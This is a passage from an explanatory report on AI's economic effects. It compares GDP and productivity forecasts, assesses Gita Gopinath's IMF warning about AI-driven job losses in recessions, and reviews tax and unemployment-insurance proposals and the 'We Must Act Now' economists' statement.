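| Cazzaniga and colleagues, third scenario | GDP, UK | 1.5 | 16% |
| McKinsey, including other automation | GDP, advanced economies | 1.5–3.4 | 16–40% |

On this scale Georgieva is in the middle, and closer to Goldman Sachs than to Acemoglu.

At the IMF's meetings in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited a far higher forecast from one of the company's internal models, with US output reaching about $44 trillion by 2030 (Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026)). He conceded that such growth, from $30 trillion, sounds "very outlandish", but said it follows if the technology keeps improving (The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026)).

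The $44.4 trillion figure comes from the most extreme of three scenarios. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) gives $34.1 trillion for the modest scenario and about $36 trillion for the middle one. Starting from $30 trillion, GDP would have to grow about 10 percent a year for four years to reach the extreme figure, roughly 5 percent a year to reach the middle one and 3.3 percent to reach the modest one.

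News reports of the speech did not make clear whether these amounts include inflation. They probably do not, because if they did, inflation of 2 percent would leave real growth of only 1.3 percent a year in the modest case, which would be odd for a scenario in which AI helps the economy. Even with inflation included, the extreme case needs real growth of about 8 percent.

Anthropic has an interest in high expectations, and it was preparing to go public at the time (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026)). Few people seem to share such expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80 percent of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like it did in 2026 (EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026)).

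### What the data can rule out

Output per hour in US businesses has recently grown by about 2 percent a year. Aghion and Bunel put US labour productivity growth at 2.2 percent a year during the computer and internet boom of 1996 to 2007, and at 1 percent a year from 2008 to 2017. Their figures may not cover exactly the same businesses as the recent one, but productivity is clearly growing faster than it did in the 2010s.

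That fits most of the forecasts in the table. If AI accounts for the whole improvement, it is already adding about a point a year, as Haskel expects, while a fifteenth of the improvement would match Acemoglu's forecast. The growth rate alone can't separate AI's effect from the business cycle, ordinary investment or measurement error, and an effect of 0.07 points, as Acemoglu's forecast implies, would be too small to detect anyway.

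GDP is no better as a test, because an economy can grow quickly while it builds data centres even if nobody has yet found a profitable use for them. Georgieva describes the present AI boom as a boost to demand, as companies spend heavily on data centres and equipment, and expects the larger productivity gains to come later.

The data show that the United States is not yet on track for Anthropic's extreme scenario. Growth of 10 percent a year would require output per hour to rise almost as fast, because working hours can't expand that much. The growth could still come late, but each year of ordinary growth raises the rate needed in the remaining years. If output grew by 3 percent in the first of the four years, it would have to grow by about 13 percent in each of the other three.

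Evidence from workplaces is also a reason for some caution in generalizing from experiments. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites a study of Danish administrative records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. Workers may save time on a task without their employer producing much more or paying them differently.

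### Why a small gain in output does not make jobs safe

AI could put millions out of work even if it raises productivity as little as Acemoglu estimates, because a firm will replace workers for a small saving. His estimate therefore does not refute Gopinath's warning about jobs. Suppose an insurer spends $5 million a year on 100 claims clerks and can buy software that does the same work for $4.9 million. Switching to the software would cut the cost of that work by 2 percent and eliminate all 100 jobs.

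Jones and Tonetti derive this formally. If automation advances gradually, firms switch from workers to machines just when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. The clerks would therefore lose their jobs before the gain showed up in the statistics.

A small saving can be worse for workers than a large one, because it creates less new demand elsewhere in the economy to make up for the lost work. Cazzaniga and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where low earners lose income in the second scenario and gain only once the productivity boost is added.

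Acemoglu's results for wages show that a small net change can hide two large opposing effects and a good deal of disruption. When he treats all of AI's effect as automation, the direct effect lowers the average worker's wage by about 6 percent. Higher output and other adjustments more than make up for this, leaving the average wage about 1 percent higher.

The 4.6 percent in Acemoglu's calculation, rather than the 0.66 percent, offers some reassurance about jobs. If AI affects only tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP in ten years, it is hard to see how it could replace anything close to the 30 percent of jobs that Gopinath called at risk in advanced economies. But this is also the figure his critics have the best reasons to increase. It would rise to 10 percent if half of the exposed tasks were profitable to automate, and better models would also increase the share of tasks that are exposed.

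Forecasts that output will rise much more because AI will do more of the work are therefore no reassurance to workers. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, which has 10 percent growth, owners of capital receive a larger share of output than workers do, and job prospects worsen for many knowledge workers.

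## Whether the recession warning and the policy advice were alarmist, prudent or vague

The output forecasts cover a decade, but Gopinath worries mainly about the next recession. In a May 2024 speech in Geneva, which the IMF published, she argued that in good years firms earn enough to invest in automation and still keep workers who contribute less than before. In a downturn, they let those workers go to cut costs. Past recessions mostly eliminated routine jobs, but AI can also do skilled office work, so she warned that the next one could bring "unprecedented job losses".

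She thought AI could then make the downturn worse in other ways. Record numbers of unemployed people would struggle to repay their debts. Automated trading systems, whose training data included no recession of this kind, might all sell risky assets at once, and the resulting fall in prices would seem to justify the sales. Companies that rely on AI to plan production might repeatedly misjudge demand, causing delays and shortages.

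### Whether recessions speed up automation

Gopinath's main evidence was a study by the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. She said it showed that nearly 90 percent of US job losses related to automation since the mid-1980s had come in the first year of recessions. But Jaimovich and Siu measured the loss of routine jobs, which consist largely of repetitive tasks. Those jobs can also disappear when a factory moves abroad or loses its customers. Most economists consider automation the main cause of the long decline in routine work, so Gopinath's description is roughly right, but we can't tell from the 90 percent figure how many of the jobs were lost to automation.

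The figure also concerns when jobs are lost. Suppose automation will eliminate 100 jobs in a town over ten years. If 90 of them go in a single recession year, the total is the same, but far more people are looking for work at once, and few firms are hiring. That would justify a warning even if the recession didn't increase the number of jobs AI eliminated in the long run.

The best support for her argument comes from a study of job advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers raised skill requirements more in the US metropolitan areas that the 2008 crisis hit hardest. The difference lasted until at least the end of 2015, and firms that raised requirements also tended to invest more. The effect was strongest in routine office work, which is close to what AI now does well.

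According to Caitlin Dutta's summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, they favour the theory that recessions force less productive firms to close while more modern ones survive. But in Gopinath's account, the surviving firms dismiss workers they had kept on. Both could happen in the same recession.

Her claim about Western Europe is much weaker. She said that automation after the financial crisis led to the most severe jobless recovery ever seen there and in the United States. Seven years earlier, in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) had studied 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They confirmed the American pattern. In the two years after a recession ended, US employment used to grow by just over 5 percent, but since the early 1990s it had grown by just under 1 percent.

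In the other countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did no worse than others. Graetz and Michaels concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. Their data end in 2011 and so cover only the start of the recovery from the financial crisis.

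In *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025) followed 15 countries until 2018 and found that the recession had slowed automation. Routine jobs declined overall, but they held up better in the industries that suffered most. The annual growth rate of routine employment was about 2 percentage points higher in an industry near the top of the range for how severely the recession hit than in one near the bottom. The worst-hit industries also cut investment in information technology.

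They attribute part of the contrast with the United States to labour law. Routine jobs declined more in less regulated labour markets, probably because the cost of hiring and firing falls further there in a recession. Gopinath's warning therefore fits the United States better than Europe. She does not discuss dismissal rules in her speech, although they may be one reason European workers avoided what she described.

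However, AI may not follow the European pattern. Recessions can slow automation because firms that are short of money and unsure of demand put off buying machines. Firms can pay for AI by the month or by use, which makes it easier than a robot to adopt in a bad year, though only a recession would show how much this matters.

Even if recessions do speed up automation, the word "unprecedented" needs more support than Gopinath gave it. She reasoned that about 30 percent of jobs in advanced economies were at risk, so more workers than ever could be replaced. That figure comes from a ranking of occupations, and the damage would also depend on how many of these workers firms replaced. Replacing one in 30 of them would eliminate 1 percent of all jobs, which is well within the range of past recessions, while replacing one in three would eliminate 10 percent, which would be a catastrophe. She did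 not suggest which was more realistic.

Her points about trading and supply chains are plausible, but she gave no estimate of the damage and no example of a crisis that AI had made worse. Axios' *How AI could roil the next economic crisis* reported that Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, was about to raise similar concerns about trading models that even their designers do not understand.

### What Gopinath and the IMF's staff advised

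Gopinath asked governments to take these steps:

- Reconsider corporate tax breaks that favour investments which replace workers, without creating a special tax on AI.
- Invest more in education and training.
- Make unemployment insurance more generous, extend it to more people and let them keep their entitlements when they change jobs. Governments should also consider wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job.
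- Supervise the use of AI in finance more closely, require firms to disclose how they use it, and have companies test their AI systems against unfamiliar crises.
- Track the spread of AI and analyse a wide range of scenarios for jobs, productivity and financial stability.

These are recognisable policies, and she named six economies, including the United States and Germany, whose tax systems tend to favour automation. But she did not say what any of the measures would cost, how generous benefits should be or how quickly governments should act.

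*Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, another staff discussion note, by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), provided some of the missing detail less than three weeks later. They thanked Gopinath for feedback and guidance. They compared countries by marginal effective tax rates, which measure how much taxes raise the return an investment must earn to break even. If the rate is lower for software than for buildings, the tax system encourages firms to buy software.

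Most countries tax software and computer hardware more heavily than buildings. Gopinath's tax advice therefore applies only to the minority that tax them more lightly, as she implied by naming only a few countries. It is also hard to say which investments replace workers. Brollo and colleagues cite evidence that software generally does, while computer hardware replaces low-skilled workers but helps high-skilled ones.

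They agreed with her that governments should not introduce a special AI tax, because it would be hard to define, firms could relabel their assets to avoid it, and AI systems can easily move abroad. Yet their simulations give some support to a temporary tax on automation. Using such a tax to fund unemployment benefits, rather than taxing wages, left people better off when displaced workers faced high costs in moving to new jobs, but worse off when those costs were modest. A recession with record job losses is the sort of case in which the tax would help, so Gopinath's warning is slightly at odds with her rejection of it, although the practical objections to the tax's design remain.

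The evidence on unemployment insurance is encouraging but limited. Brollo and colleagues studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 2000 and 2007. Robots reduced wages about two-thirds less in states with more generous benefits, probably because people could take the time to find a job that suited them. Benefits made no difference to the fall in employment. Gopinath was accurate in claiming only that benefits might soften the effect on wages, but they would not prevent the job losses she warned about.

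The note also gives an example of how to adjust unemployment benefits in a downturn. Once unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above its normal rate, the share of former wages that benefits replace rises by 0.6 points for each point of extra unemployment. If unemployment were 3 points above normal, benefits that usually replace 50 percent of a worker's former wage would replace 51.8 percent. In the simulations, this worked better than a permanent increase, which discouraged people from looking for work. The rule is precise, but the increase is small for a crisis of the kind Gopinath described.

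### How specific the rival proposals are

Two American politicians have called for the special tax that Gopinath rejected. Elizabeth Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, argued that AI could greatly widen the gap between the very rich and everyone else, and that "it’s time to tax AI and invest in people". Greg Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, proposed taxing AI providers on the computing power they use and on tokens, the units of text by which they measure usage, with a higher rate for usage by big corporations. The money would pay for a public jobs programme like the one that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s.

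Casar is more definite than Gopinath about whom to tax and what the tax should achieve. He wants Congress to adjust the rate so that AI does not raise unemployment. But he doesn't give a starting rate or estimate what the jobs would cost. Unemployment also rises in recessions for reasons unrelated to AI, so the government could raise the tax in response to job losses that AI did not cause. On the other hand, a higher tax during a recession would discourage firms from replacing workers just when Gopinath expects them to do so.

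Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood of the University of Virginia would object to much of Casar's tax. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they estimate that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, and recommend relying more on consumption taxes as AI erodes that source. They would accept a tax on chatbot subscriptions bought for personal use, but not one on computing power or business use, which would discourage investment and make the economy poorer. They would consider taxing the resources that AI systems accumulate only if such systems came to run companies by themselves. They disclosed that Korinek held an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic at the time.

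Korinek and Lockwood are clear about what to tax but give no rates. Their framework also shows a difficulty with Gopinath's first recommendation. If a government ended tax breaks for software, it would tax productive investment more, which they want to avoid. It could satisfy both by giving other investments equally generous tax breaks, but then it would have to find the revenue elsewhere.

The most detailed numbers come from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* by the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026). The paper compares US federal debt after 30 years in four scenarios with official projections.

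| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Change in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | −39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
| Jobs are lost and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | −49% of GDP |
| Many jobs are lost permanently | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | −49% of GDP |

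The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the one above it but does not reduce debt any further, because the US taxes income from capital less than income from work. This partly supports Gopinath's argument in March 2026 that governments would need to tax capital more if AI shifted income towards owners of capital. Still, the extra growth would limit the rise in debt, from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to about 126 percent instead of 175 percent, before any new spending on people who had lost their jobs.

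Dynan and colleagues are also more specific about the limits of the help Gopinath recommended. US unemployment insurance generally replaces about half a worker's wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, which may be too short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. A US wage insurance scheme paid half the difference between old and new wages, for up to two years, to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Studies found that it helped people return to work, but its authorization lapsed, so it excludes anyone who lost a job after June 2022.

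One suggestion from Dynan and colleagues suits Gopinath's scenario particularly well. Congress could pass a law now that starts extra help automatically if unemployment stays above a set level, since layoffs in a recession can happen much faster than lawmakers agree on a response. But Dynan and colleagues gave no probabilities for their scenarios and did not estimate the cost of such insurance. They also assumed jobs would disappear at a moderate pace, so their figures do not cover the sudden loss that Gopinath fears.

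It is fair to call Gopinath's advice vague about costs and amounts, but most of the people who have offered alternatives are vague about them too. Her proposed measures were about as specific as theirs.

### "We Must Act Now" and other verdicts

In July 2026, Gopinath signed a much vaguer warning, an 88-word statement called "We Must Act Now". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. By then Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by its release, and within days the number was approaching 2,000. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* names Gopinath among the signatories.

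The statement's signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics of such AI, and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people.

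Acemoglu signed too, despite his low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He told the New York Times that AI could be very disruptive if it did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster, but he still doubts it will move as fast as its promoters claim (The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*). Axios reported that he also called the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same text.

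John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution thought the statement reckless. "You must be kidding," he wrote, objecting that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and argued that steering had destroyed nuclear power. His objection is reasonable when a call to steer AI does not specify how. It has less force against Gopinath's advice in Geneva, most of which was about helping workers and understanding the risks. Ending a tax break for automation would even remove one way governments already steer investment.

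Other critics thought the statement was too vague to do harm. The Next Web complained that the signatories did not offer "a single concrete policy". Fortune (2026) read the statement as an admission that economists were "flying blind". Gopinath had used the same words in Geneva to describe governments that entered a recession without understanding AI. If Fortune's reading is right, much of the research she asked for in 2024 had still not been done two years later.

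The breadth of agreement is good evidence that many economists now consider preparation urgent, including some who used to play down the danger to jobs. Readers can infer little from it about how large the effects will be, because the statement mostly describes what AI "may" or "could" do. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of mass displacement can sign it as honestly as someone who thinks it likely. Tyler Cowen and Acemoglu both signed it, although in 2024 Cowen considered a productivity gain ten times Acemoglu's estimate plausible.

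Sixteen leading economists surveyed by the Wall Street Journal a month earlier were divided over how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes these results from the newsletter Platformer.

Two people on a panel with Georgieva in Bangkok that October gave their views on the dangers of AI, though neither was responding to Gopinath. Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and kill people. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied, "I think it’s worse than you describe," and imagined the race taking place at night, perhaps without brakes. He was talking about the lack of regulation for very powerful AI, so his reply is not evidence that he thought the IMF had underestimated job losses.

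Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, took a more moderate view. He compared AI with the growth of trade, which made the world richer overall but caused millions of people to lose their livelihoods. "You have to find a way to help the losers," he said, warning of a backlash if they were not helped (Kurtenbach).

His comparison is a good argument for calling Gopinath's advice prudent. Better unemployment insurance and training would also help people who lose their jobs to trade or older technology, so the money would not be wasted if the recession she warned about never came. Competition from China eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and Dynan and colleagues point out that much of the policy debate began only after the damage had become entrenched. Employment in the affected areas generally recovered later, but almost entirely because new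 people took the jobs.
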